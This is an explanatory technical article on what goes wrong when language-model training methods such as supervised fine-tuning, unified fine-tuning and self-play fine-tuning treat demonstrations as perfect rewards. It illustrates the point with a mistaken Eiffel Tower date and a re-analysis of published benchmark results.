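# What goes wrong when human demonstrations are treated as perfect rewards

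## Demonstrations, rewards and the assumption of a perfect demonstrator

Developers train many AI systems on demonstrations, which are responses or sequences of actions that a person or another model supplies as examples to copy. The person or model that supplies them is the demonstrator. Chatbots learn this way from written answers, robots from recorded movements, and game-playing programs from recorded play. Some training methods also give each demonstration the highest possible score, or rank it above anything the model being trained produces, without checking how good it is.

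Suppose a company pays an annotator to write answers for a chatbot to learn from, and one prompt asks when the Eiffel Tower was finished and what it was for. The annotator writes a clear paragraph of sensible length about the World's Fair in Paris, but gives the completion date as 1887, when construction began, instead of 1889. The dataset contains only the prompt and the paragraph, with nothing to mark the error. Training treats the paragraph as the best possible answer, even though correcting the date would improve it.

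Real datasets are made in much this way. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe how they built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They hired 40 contractors using a screening test, fine-tuned GPT-3 on human demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, and then trained it on the contractors' rankings of its outputs. Researchers usually describe such data in terms that take its quality for granted. A tutorial by Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, calls the demonstrated response a "golden answer", and *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) describes fine-tuning on demonstrations as exposing the model only to "optimal responses".

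### Policies, rewards and the training formulas

A language model is, mathematically, a rule that gives every possible response a probability. Researchers call such a rule a policy and write $\pi(y \mid x)$ for the probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the probability of a whole response is a product over its tokens:

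$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_j \pi(y_j \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1})$$

A reward $r(x, y)$ is a number that measures how good response $y$ is as an answer to $x$. Nobody can look up the true reward of the Eiffel Tower paragraph. Training data provide only evidence about it, and the methods rest on different assumptions about what that evidence is.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of the demonstrated responses. It minimises the loss

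$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,[\log \pi(y \mid x)],$$

where the average runs over the demonstrations. No reward appears in the formula, and an excellent demonstration counts exactly as much as a poor one. The loss is lowest, as Zeng and colleagues show, when the policy's distribution of responses matches the demonstrator's. If a fifth of the annotators' answers gave 1887, a policy that fitted them exactly would also give 1887 a fifth of the time. SFT is the language-model form of behavioural cloning, which Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe as the most straightforward kind of imitation learning: supervised learning on recorded decisions.

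A preference pair carries different information. It consists of two responses to one prompt, with a label for the better one. The standard account of how such labels arise is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ depends on the gap between their rewards:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

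In this model, two equally good responses each get half the votes. A response that is better by one point gets 73% of them, and one that is better by four points gets 98%. The model therefore allows for mistaken labels, mostly between responses of similar quality.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to many such pairs and then train the policy to score well on it, with a penalty for drifting too far:

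$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it stood after SFT. The KL coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the policy to that reference. This objective has an exact solution,

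$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

with $Z(x)$ there only to make the probabilities sum to one. Each extra point of reward multiplies a response's odds against its rivals by $e^{1/\beta}$. That is a factor of about 7 when $\beta$ is 0.5, and of about 22,000 when $\beta$ is 0.1. An undeserved point of reward for the 1887 paragraph is a minor matter in a tightly held policy and a large one in a loosely held policy.

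Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, read the solution backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward as $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus $\beta \log Z(x)$. The last term is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry gap. What remains is the implicit reward:

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

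The implicit reward is the score that a policy in effect gives a response. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a response has an implicit reward of about 0.07 if it is twice as likely under the policy as under the reference model, zero if it is equally likely, and about −0.07 if it is half as likely. Direct preference optimisation trains the policy to give the preferred response in each pair a higher implicit reward than the other, without a separate reward model.

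This approach also lets developers use demonstrations in training methods built for scores and preferences. *UFT* (Wang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) gives every demonstrated response a score of 1, "the highest reward in consideration". Self-play fine-tuning instead pairs each demonstration with a response from the model itself and labels the demonstration as the better of the two. Both methods assign these scores or labels without anyone first comparing the responses.

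### Reading a reward off behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers what someone was trying to achieve from what they did. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000), which brought the problem into AI research, defined it as extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior". *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) likewise modelled the expert, for instance a driver, as trying to maximise a weighted sum of known features.

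Assuming that the demonstrator acts optimally does not determine the reward function, because a function that scores every action the same makes any behaviour optimal. Ng and Russell therefore added heuristics that favour reward functions under which the observed behaviour scores as far above the alternatives as possible.

People make mistakes, though, and the field soon moved to demonstrators who choose well most of the time, a shift that Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) recount in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*. The standard model is the Boltzmann-rational one. A person choosing from a set of options $C$ picks option $c$ with probability

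$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp(b \cdot r(c))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(b \cdot r(c'))}$$

The rationality coefficient $b$ describes how reliably the person chooses the better options. When $b$ is 0, the person chooses at random. Many papers write this coefficient as $\beta$, which invites confusion with the KL coefficient $\beta$, a training setting that developers choose rather than a claim about a person. With two options and $b$ equal to 1, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry.

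Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive the Boltzmann formula for a person who, on average, comes within some margin of the best reward. Of all the distributions that fit that description, the Boltzmann distribution has maximum entropy, meaning it assumes the least beyond that. A wider margin means a lower $b$. The paper also points out that whoever builds the model may get the set of options $C$ wrong for a demonstration. It contains everything the person could have done instead, and nobody wrote those options down, whereas in a comparison they are on the screen.

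Take the Eiffel Tower prompt and pretend that only three answers exist. On a scale from 0 to 10, the paragraph with the right date has a reward of 9, the annotator's paragraph 7, and the model's usual answer, accurate but thin, 5. With $b$ at 0.5, an annotator would write the 1887 version 24% of the time. With $b$ at 1 the figure is 12%, and with $b$ at 5 it is about one time in 22,000. As $b$ goes to infinity the slip becomes impossible, since only options with the maximum reward keep any probability. In that limit, as Jeon and colleagues show, a choice $c^*$ turns into a hard constraint on the reward:

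$$r(c^*) \ge r(c) \quad \text{for every } c \in C$$

Giving a demonstration the highest available reward implies the same inequality, that no other answer is better. Under the Boltzmann model, the fact that someone wrote the demonstration justifies this conclusion only when the rationality coefficient $b$ is infinite. A developer who scores every demonstration this way therefore assumes, perhaps without realizing it, that annotators cannot make mistakes.

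The size of $b$ can greatly change an inference about what the annotator wants. Under one hypothesis, the annotator cares about dates, and the three rewards are 9, 7 and 5 as before. Under another, the annotator is indifferent to dates, so the correct and incorrect paragraphs both get 9 and the thin answer gets 5. With $b$ at 0.5, the 1887 paragraph has a probability of 24% under the first hypothesis and 47% under the second, so seeing it favours indifference by about two to one, and a few correct dates elsewhere would reverse that. With $b$ infinite, the probabilities are zero and one half, so a single slip permanently rules out the true hypothesis that the annotator cares about dates. Experiments by Ghosal and colleagues indicate that overestimating $b$ is also harmful outside toy examples.

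### What "perfect" can mean

Talk of optimal or golden demonstrations runs together three claims of different strength:

- **Better than usual:** the demonstration beats the model's usual answer.
- **Unbeaten:** no possible answer is better than the demonstration.
- **Uniquely best:** every other answer is worse.

The rewards in this table are invented, on the same 0 to 10 scale. "Best alternative" means the best answer other than the demonstration.

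| Case | Demonstration | Model's usual answer | Best alternative | Better than usual? | Unbeaten? | Uniquely best? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless demonstration | 4 | 5 | 9 | no | no | no |
| The 1887 paragraph | 7 | 5 | 9 | yes | no | no |
| Correct, and so is a paraphrase | 9 | 5 | 9 | yes | yes | no |
| Correct, with no equal | 9 | 5 | 7 | yes | yes | yes |

Each claim asks for more than the one before it. (There is one wrinkle. If the model's usual answer is already as good as any answer can be, an unbeaten demonstration only ties with it.)

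The methods make different assumptions about the demonstration. Labelling it the winner of a preference pair assumes only that it is better than one other response. That label can still be wrong, because a model's responses vary, and a demonstration that is better than the typical response can be worse than an unusually good one. Giving the demonstration the top score assumes that no response is better. Zeng and colleagues make the same distinction between IRL, whose likelihood compares one response with all possible responses, and preference learning, which compares it with one other.

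The requirement that the demonstration be uniquely best is less obvious. When a prompt has a single demonstration, the SFT loss for it reaches zero only if the policy gives that response a probability of 1, which leaves none for an equally good paraphrase. Inference with an infinite $b$ also favors reward functions that make the demonstration uniquely best. Ghosal and colleagues show from the Boltzmann formula that a reward function under which the demonstration ties for best with one other option gets half the likelihood of one under which it is the only best option.

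Zeng and colleagues note that IRL training always treats the demonstration as the preferred response, and call this "reasonable, under the assumption that expert data are of high quality". That assumption could fail even with the models of 2023. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta's developers collected 27,540 demonstrations for their chat model, then manually compared human-written answers with the fine-tuned model's own for 180 examples. They were surprised to find that the model's answers were often competitive, and concluded that they could shift annotation effort from writing answers to comparing them. A check of 180 examples can't establish how often the human answers were worse, but it is reason enough to measure whether demonstrations are better than the model's usual answers instead of assuming it.

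### Three possible harms

If the assumption is false, it might do damage in three ways. First, the model might get no better than its demonstrator. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek-AI argues that training on human reasoning leaves a model's performance "inherently capped" by the examples, and gives this as a reason to try training without them. Sun and van der Schaar make the related point that policies that learn only from a fixed set of recorded behaviour cannot try behaviour outside that set.

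A model could stay below its demonstrator's level without copying the demonstrator's particular mistakes, so copied errors are a separate problem. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A language model should know about the misconception but not assert it in half of its answers. Errors can also come from demonstrations written by another model. *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs*, a 2025 paper on a model for advising students, traces four audited errors, including a nonexistent medical degree at Stanford, to the same kinds of error in the model's training answers, which Gemini 1.0 Pro had written.

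The last possible harm is a wrong conclusion about what the person wants. Even good demonstrations are limited evidence of this. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024) warn in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment* that demonstrations alone cannot precisely fix the boundary between permissible and impermissible actions, so they add preference pairs. The problem is worse when the system relies on false assumptions about how people choose, which researchers call misspecification. They measure the resulting harm as regret, the true reward lost by acting on a wrongly learned reward. In the Eiffel Tower case, a system that had concluded that dates do not matter might write 1887 instead of 1889, for a regret of 9 − 7 = 2 points. It would also give no weight to getting medicine doses or tax deadlines right, even though no annotator had made a mistake on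 those questions.

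## Scoring every demonstration 1: unified fine-tuning

Unified fine-tuning (UFT) explicitly gives every demonstration the top score, so we can use its formula to calculate the effect of treating demonstrations as perfect. Wang and colleagues, mainly at Salesforce, first posted the method in October 2024 and revised the paper in May 2026. Training on scored or ranked answers after SFT, a stage the paper calls alignment, often undoes some of what the model gained from the demonstrations. To prevent this, UFT mixes the two kinds of data and trains on everything at once.

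Mixing demonstrations with scored answers requires a common format. A scored answer has a prompt, a response and a score between 0 and 1, but a demonstration has no score. Wang and colleagues give every demonstration a 1, on the grounds that such responses are "considered of high quality, typically labeled by experts in the field". A demonstration containing an error, such as the Eiffel Tower paragraph with the wrong date, would also get a 1.

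### How the score enters the loss

The loss comes from an earlier method for scored answers, unified alignment, which Wang, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *UNA*, built on the implicit reward. The term $\beta \log Z(x)$ does not cancel when a method scores a single response instead of comparing two, and computing it exactly would mean summing over every possible response. UNA sets the term to zero. The implicit reward, squeezed into the range from 0 to 1 by the function $\sigma$, then has to match the score $s$ by itself:

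$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right) - s\right)^2\right]$$

UFT's reference model is the pretrained model, since there is no earlier SFT stage. Wang and colleagues write out this squared error for demonstrations, with $s = 1$, and leave the choice of error measure open for scored answers. The arithmetic below uses the squared error for both.

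When training starts, the policy and the reference model are identical, so the log-ratio is 0 for every response and $\sigma$ is 0.5. The "push" on a response is the rate at which the loss falls as its implicit reward rises, which is $2(s - \sigma)\,\sigma(1 - \sigma)$. For a demonstration, with a score of 1, this is 2 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.25. For an answer with a score of 0.6, it is 2 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.05, so the push on the demonstration is five times as large.

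Training stops raising the probability of the answer scored 0.6 when $\sigma$ reaches 0.6, at an implicit reward of 0.405. Wang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.01, so the log-ratio at that point is 40.5. For a demonstration, which is scored 1, training would stop raising the probability only at an infinite log-ratio.

| Response | Score | Push at the start | Log-ratio at which the push ends |
|---|---|---|---|
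| Any demonstration, right or wrong | 1 | 0.25 | never |
| Very good rated answer | 0.9 | 0.20 | 220 |
| Flawed rated answer | 0.6 | 0.05 | 40.5 |
| Middling rated answer | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Poor rated answer | 0.3 | −0.10 | −85 |

These changes are enormous. A log-ratio of 40.5 means the response has become about $4 \times 10^{17}$ times as likely as before. Because a probability cannot exceed 1, this can happen only to a response that was extremely unlikely to begin with (as any particular paragraph is). Suppose the reference model gives a demonstration a log-probability of −50. Even if training made the model certain to produce it, the log-ratio would be only 50, the implicit reward 0.5, and $\sigma$ about 0.62. The demonstration would still be far short of its target, and the push would be 71% as strong as at the start.

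An answer with a reference log-probability of −40 cannot quite reach even a target score of 0.6. Targets of 0.6 and 1 then both drive its probability toward 1, though with different strength. The score can rise further for longer and less likely responses. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that UNA's implicit reward can grow without limit when the reference model gives a good response a negligible probability. The sigmoid keeps the loss bounded, but log-probability can still rise most for the demonstrations least like the model's own writing.

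### What happens to a flawed demonstration

The scored answers in the UFT experiments come from the HelpSteer2 dataset, whose rating guide suggests how a person would have rated the 1887 paragraph. Raters use scales from 0 to 4, and according to *HelpSteer2* (2024) a response that mixes correct and incorrect information gets a 2 for correctness. The UNA paper combines the ratings as 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence. The paragraph would score 4.7 out of 7.6, or about 0.62, if it got a 2 for helpfulness (because it gets half of the question wrong), a 2 for correctness and a 4 for coherence.

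UFT replaces that figure with 1. Training then pushes the model toward the wrong date more than four times as hard as it would with a rater's score, and the push never ends. It is even stronger than the push toward an accurate answer that raters scored 0.9, because raters found something to improve in that answer, while nobody checked the one with the wrong date.

A realistic score would have protected the model only partly. Because UNA drops the term with $Z(x)$, 0.5 is always the neutral score in this loss, however good the model already is. An answer with a score of 0.6 becomes more likely even if the model's usual answer would have scored 0.8. So the 1887 paragraph would still teach the model the wrong date, but less strongly. The lower score helps mainly when other training examples teach the model to get dates right, because those examples then have relatively more influence.

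### The demonstrations in the experiments

Wang and colleagues took 20,000 demonstrations from the UltraChat dataset. ChatGPT wrote them, not experts or any other people. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2023) explain in *Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations* that they had two copies of ChatGPT, one playing a user and the other an assistant, produce about 1.5 million dialogues. ChatGPT also generated most of the opening questions by listing 30 broad topics, then subtopics, then questions about each. A final filter removed excessively polite phrases such as "Thank you" to make the dialogues more realistic. The dataset's published statistics cover its size, length, diversity and coherence (as graded by ChatGPT), but not its factual accuracy.

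The scored answers came from HelpSteer2, which has 10,679 prompts with two responses each, as *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) describes. This accounts for the roughly 20,000 examples in the UFT paper. The experiments used people's ratings to score these responses, but gave unchecked ChatGPT answers the maximum score.

The team trained Mistral 7B and Qwen 32B using LoRA, which trains small add-on weight matrices instead of changing all the weights. They compared UFT with SFT alone and with SFT followed by one of three alignment methods: direct preference optimisation (DPO), UNA, or Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels. The clearest differences were on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether it repeats common falsehoods. The TruthfulQA figures measure the probability the model gives to the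 true options in a list, so they do not directly measure the accuracy of its free-form writing.

| Training | Mistral, IFEval | Mistral, TruthfulQA | Qwen, IFEval | Qwen, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None after pretraining | 23.22 | 42.58 | 42.98 | 57.75 |
| SFT on demonstrations | 29.50 | 51.06 | 47.48 | 58.81 |
| UFT on demonstrations only | 28.89 | 51.18 | 46.36 | 58.96 |
| SFT, then DPO | 26.64 | 47.83 | 47.48 | 58.54 |
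| SFT, then KTO | 25.17 | 49.67 | 53.03 | 59.77 |
| SFT, then UNA | 26.82 | 49.54 | 57.33 | 62.74 |
| UFT on both kinds of data | 46.03 | 54.05 | 64.05 | 66.70 |

UFT on the mixed data scores best in every column. On Mistral, it beats the best staged method by 19 points on IFEval, though part of that gap may reflect how badly the staged runs went. On AlpacaEval, a test where a judge model compares written answers, the SFT model's outputs averaged 908 in length and won 8.07% of comparisons. After any of the three alignment methods, average length rose to roughly 5,000 or 6,000 and the win rate dropped to between 0.6% and 1.3%. Those numbers are much closer to the untuned base model's (6,554 and 0.31%) than to those of the SFT model the runs started from.

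The Qwen results are probably the better guide, because Qwen's staged runs mostly improved on SFT alone. UFT still beats SFT followed by UNA by 6.7 points on IFEval and 4.0 on TruthfulQA, and the two score almost the same on AlpacaEval.

UFT's advantage over SFT nearly disappears when training uses only demonstrations. Mistral's average over six older benchmarks rises from 63.17 with SFT to 64.25 with UFT, but almost all of that gain comes from GSM8K, a school mathematics test. The paper reports ten wins in fourteen tests for Qwen, but its tables show seven wins, two ties and five losses. The large gains come from training on both kinds of data together, so they are weak evidence on whether 1 is the right score for a demonstration.

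### More demonstrations, lower TruthfulQA

In one experiment, Wang and colleagues did vary the influence of the demonstrations. They kept the 20,000 scored answers fixed and trained Mistral on those plus between 16,000 and 260,000 demonstrations.

| Demonstrations | Share of the mix | TruthfulQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 44% | 56.69 | 44.21 |
| 20,000 | 50% | 54.05 | 46.03 |
| 32,000 | 62% | 54.38 | 46.76 |
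| 65,000 | 76% | 52.35 | 41.91 |
| 130,000 | 87% | 50.17 | 44.20 |
| 260,000 | 93% | 50.17 | 45.80 |

TruthfulQA falls by 6.5 points from the smallest set to the largest, while IFEval shows no clear trend. The paper gives one figure per mix and no error bars, so the small reversal between 20,000 and 32,000 may be noise, but the overall direction is fairly clear. Even the lowest TruthfulQA score is well above the base model's 42.58, so the extra demonstrations undid only part of the improvement from training.

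Every run scored demonstrations 1 and the experiment changed only their number, so it cannot isolate the effect of that score. Adding demonstrations and raising their score both increase their influence. Suppose for simplicity that raters had scored all 20,000 HelpSteer2 answers 0.6. Demonstrations scored 1 would then supply 80% of the total push at the start of training in the smallest mix and 98% in the largest. If the demonstrations also scored 0.6, their shares would be 44% and 93%.

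Simple dilution would produce much the same curve. Mistral scored 51.18 when UFT trained it on demonstrations alone. In the UNA paper, it scored 55.09 after training on the scored answers alone, though with a different $\beta$ and larger add-on matrices. The scores in the mixing experiment run from slightly above 55.09 to slightly below 51.18, as one would expect if adding demonstrations just drew the model towards the demonstrations-only result. Li and colleagues derive this kind of behaviour for their own joint method in a simplified setting with a fixed list of responses. In that setting, the final policy is a weighted average of the policies learned from demonstrations and from preferences, with weights that depend on the amount of each kind of data.

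Dilution does not explain why these demonstrations lead to a TruthfulQA score of about 50. The model may have copied errors or confident guesses from ChatGPT's answers, but the paper does not examine those answers.

Other data suggest that demonstrations can draw quite different models towards a similar level. In *RLSR*, Wang, Wong and Belkin (2025) ran SFT on three models with 100,000 examples from TULU, a dataset they describe as human-labelled. On TruthfulQA, Llama 8B rose from 45.23 to 49.22, while Qwen 7B fell from 56.37 to 48.86 and Qwen 32B from 57.76 to 48.60. The models started more than 12 points apart and finished within one point of each other. With only three models and one benchmark, this could be a coincidence, but it is what one would expect if copying held each model near the level of its examples, which helps a model that starts below that level and hurts one that starts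 above it. In the UFT paper, by contrast, 20,000 UltraChat demonstrations hardly moved Qwen 32B, so the amount and type of training matter too.

### The case for a score of 1

One defence of UFT is that its score of 1 only makes explicit an assumption SFT already makes, since SFT also ignores the quality of demonstrations. Wang and colleagues argue that their loss has the same goal as SFT's, because driving the implicit reward towards infinity maximises the probability of the demonstrated response. *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) also puts SFT and preference learning in a single framework, treating SFT as a special case of learning an implicit reward.

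UFT may even be gentler than SFT. The SFT loss pushes a demonstration's log-probability up equally hard however likely the demonstration has become. Under UFT the push weakens as the log-ratio grows, falling to a tenth of its initial strength at a log-ratio of 200. The team attribute UFT's advantage on demonstrations alone to a KL term that keeps the policy near the pretrained model. That explanation is only partly convincing, because both losses for a single demonstration are lowest at a probability of 1, and the reference model affects only how quickly training gets there. The best learning rate for UFT was also less than a third of the best one for SFT, which by itself would tend to keep the model closer to the pretrained one.

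Coarse scores can work well, too. In the UNA paper, Wang and colleagues added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from a related dataset, HelpSteer3, with scores of exactly 1 and 0. Mistral's TruthfulQA score rose from 55.09 to 64.62 and its IFEval score from 37.25 to 51.28. They caution that the comparison is not direct, since the second model saw more data. But the result shows that many responses can receive the maximum score without making a model less truthful. Unlike in UFT, someone had compared each of those responses with an alternative, and the data included the losing responses with a score of 0.

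There is also a practical argument for trusting the demonstrator. If a specialist writes a proof or diagnosis that ordinary raters cannot follow, those raters' scores may be less reliable than a fixed score of 1. Ratings also cost money and add their own errors, while a fixed score is free. The argument works for a small set of expert answers, if one exists. It is much weaker for UltraChat, where the demonstrator was a 2023 chatbot and many people could have checked its answers.

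### Scoring demonstrations like any other answer

The obvious alternative is to have the same raters or reward model score demonstrations and other answers on one scale. The 1887 paragraph would score 0.62, and a corrected version perhaps 0.95. As the arithmetic showed, the loss also needs a better neutral point than a fixed 0.5, which can make a mediocre demonstration more likely even when the model can already do better.

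Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, found a way to supply one. They replace an answer's raw score with its quantile $q$, the share of the reference model's own answers to that prompt that score no higher. Since quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever the original scores looked like, $Z(x)$ has an exact value, and to a close approximation the target for the implicit reward becomes

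$$q - 1 - \beta \log \beta.$$

Suppose the 1887 paragraph is better than 80% of the reference model's answers. With $\beta$ at 0.1, its target is about 0.03, which would make it 35% more likely. With $\beta$ at 0.01, only answers in roughly the top 5% become more likely, so the paragraph's target is −0.15 and its probability would fall almost to zero. Even the best possible answer becomes only $1/\beta = 100$ times as likely, while the target UFT's loss sets for an answer scored 0.6 would make that answer $4 \times 10^{17}$ times as likely.

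The method did well in the paper's experiments. On LeetCode programming problems, with the share of tests passed as the score, it raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 20.9% to 32.7%, while SFT on correct solutions alone lowered it to 18.8%. The paper did not compare giving demonstrations realistic scores with giving them a fixed score of 1.

An older approach grades demonstrations by their source. *OpenChat* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) trained a 13-billion-parameter model on about 70,000 conversations that users had shared online. It gave the roughly 6,000 conversations from GPT-4 a reward of 1 and those from the weaker GPT-3.5 a lower reward, then weighted the training by these rewards. The model also saw a tag for the source of each conversation, and the developers always used the GPT-4 tag at test time. It averaged a win rate of 77.3% on three benchmarks, against 54.4%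 for Vicuna, which used the same base model with ordinary SFT. Because OpenChat added both weights and tags, the gap does not measure the effect of the rewards alone. UltraChat's answers came from the ChatGPT of early 2023, so this scheme would probably have given them the lower reward.

GRAO, a method from *Learning to Align, Aligning to Learn* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2025), comes closest to testing individual scores for demonstrations. The model writes eight answers to each prompt, and another model, DeepSeek-V3, judges whether each is better or worse than a reference answer from the dataset. The reference is then weighted by how it ranks in the group. If five of the eight answers are judged better and three worse, the reference gets a weight of about −0.25, and training makes the model less likely to produce it. If three are judged better and five worse, the weight is about +0.25, and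 the model is trained to imitate the reference.

The negative weight is appropriate for some references. In one example, a user asks whether the assistant knows the singer Adele, and the reference answer is "Sure. She's a very popular singer." People had preferred this to another response, but it is easy to improve on. The trained model's answer describes her voice and names three of her songs. With Qwen 7B on the helpfulness data, the judge preferred the GRAO model's answers to the references 64.6% of the time, compared with 31.0% for SFT and 60.9% for GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that scores only the model's own answers.

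The references were still useful, because removing the imitation term lowered a second measure, the share of answers that improved on the base model's, from 68.0% to 63.8%. But none of the experiments fixes the reference's score at the top while keeping the rest of GRAO the same.

RLSR, the method for which Wang, Wong and Belkin ran their TULU comparison, keeps the demonstration as the standard. The model writes its own answers and is rewarded for how close each is in meaning to the demonstration, measured by the cosine similarity of their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning). A copy of the demonstration gets the maximum reward, but a good paraphrase gets nearly as much. Qwen 32B, trained this way with the larger of two embedding models, scored 58.67 on TruthfulQA, about 10 points above plain SFT on the same data. So a demonstration can keep the top score without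 lowering truthfulness, if the model does not have to reproduce it word for word. However, the method would do little for the Eiffel Tower example, because paragraphs that differ only in one date are likely to have almost identical embeddings.

None of these studies trains the same model on the same mix of data twice, once with every demonstration scored 1 and once with each demonstration rated on the common scale. UFT would need few changes for such a test. Raters could score the 20,000 UltraChat answers using the HelpSteer2 guide, and a third run could give every demonstration the average of those ratings. Comparing the third run with the first would show the effect of giving all demonstrations a lower score, and comparing it with the second would show whether it helps to know which demonstrations are flawed.

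## Preferring demonstrations to the model's own answers: self-play fine-tuning

Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) assumes less than UFT, because it only labels each demonstration as better than one answer from the model in training. That label is usually correct for a weak model. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) proposed SPIN to keep improving a model after SFT without new data and without paying anyone to compare answers. However, the label never changes, so it becomes less reliable as the model improves.

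### One round of SPIN

SPIN starts with a model that has already gone through SFT, and repeats these steps:

1. Take a prompt $x$ and its demonstration $y$ from the SFT dataset.
2. Sample an answer $y'$ to the same prompt from the current model, $\pi_t$.
3. Label $y$ as the better of the two.
4. Train on these pairs to get $\pi_{t+1}$, which becomes the current model in the next round.

The loss for a pair depends on a margin $m$, the gap between the implicit rewards of the two answers:

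$$L_{\text{SPIN}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + e^{-m}\right)\right], \qquad m = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y' \mid x)}{\pi_t(y' \mid x)}$$

At the start of a round, the margin is 0 and the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. The loss falls as the margin grows. It is the DPO loss with the previous round's model as the reference, but each pair's label depends only on where the two answers came from.

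Chen and colleagues describe the process as a game between two versions of one model. The new version learns to tell demonstrations from the old version's answers and then takes over producing answers that could pass for demonstrations, but neither task involves judging which answer is better.

One of the paper's examples is a question about how most commuters in Southampton travel. The SFT model answered with exact percentages that it had probably made up. The demonstration began by acknowledging a lack of current data and named buses as the traditional favourite. Preferring the demonstration was right in this case, and after one round the model also began that way and left out the percentages. For the Eiffel Tower prompt, though, the same rule would rank the annotator's 1887 paragraph above a model answer that gave 1889.

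### Why training stops at the demonstrators' level

Chen and colleagues prove that a model gains nothing from further SPIN training once it matches $p_{\text{data}}$, the distribution of demonstrations. Take two possible answers, $a$ and $b$. If the model matches the demonstrators, the demonstrator gives $a$ and the model gives $b$ exactly as often as the reverse. Any change that widens the margin in one case narrows it equally in the other. Because the loss is convex, it rises in the second case by at least as much as it falls in the first, so no change can lower the average loss.

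Conversely, they prove that if the model does not match $p_{\text{data}}$, then for a small enough $\beta$ some other policy has a lower loss, so training continues. Both results assume that the network is flexible enough to reproduce the demonstrators' distribution.

For the logistic loss above, the paper derives the exact result of one round:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x) \left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

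An answer becomes more likely if demonstrators give it more often than the model does, and less likely if they give it less often. The formula does not include the answer's quality. When $\beta$ is 1, the two $\pi_t$ terms cancel and the model matches $p_{\text{data}}$ after one round.

If a model matches its demonstrators and users sample from it in the ordinary way, its answers are on average exactly as good as theirs. Chen and colleagues concede in their discussion of limitations that a fixed target "inherently imposes a ceiling on the performance", and they suggest changing the target during training to get past it. SFT has the same optimum as SPIN, so SPIN can get closer to the ceiling than a particular SFT run did, but it does not raise the ceiling.

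### A model that is already better than its demonstrators

Suppose demonstrators answer well 70% of the time and the model 90% of the time, independently on every prompt. For simplicity, treat all good answers as one answer and all flawed answers as another. The pairs then divide as follows.

| Demonstration | Model's answer | Share of pairs | What the label favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | 63% | neither kind |
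| Flawed | Good | 27% | flawed answers |
| Good | Flawed | 7% | good answers |
| Flawed | Flawed | 3% | neither kind |

Only 34% of the pairs contain one good and one flawed answer, and in almost four fifths of those the label is wrong. The model's odds of giving a good answer start at 9 to 1. With $\beta$ at 1, the exact update multiplies those odds by 7/27, which lowers them to 7 to 3. The model's rate of flawed answers therefore rises from 10% to 30%.

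By the same arithmetic, SPIN helps a weaker model. If the model starts at 50%, correct labels make up 35% of the pairs and wrong ones 15%, and the update lifts the model to 70%. Correct labels outnumber wrong ones exactly when the demonstrators are better than the model. SPIN therefore works early on even with many bad demonstrations, and becomes harmful only when the model overtakes the people or models it learns from.

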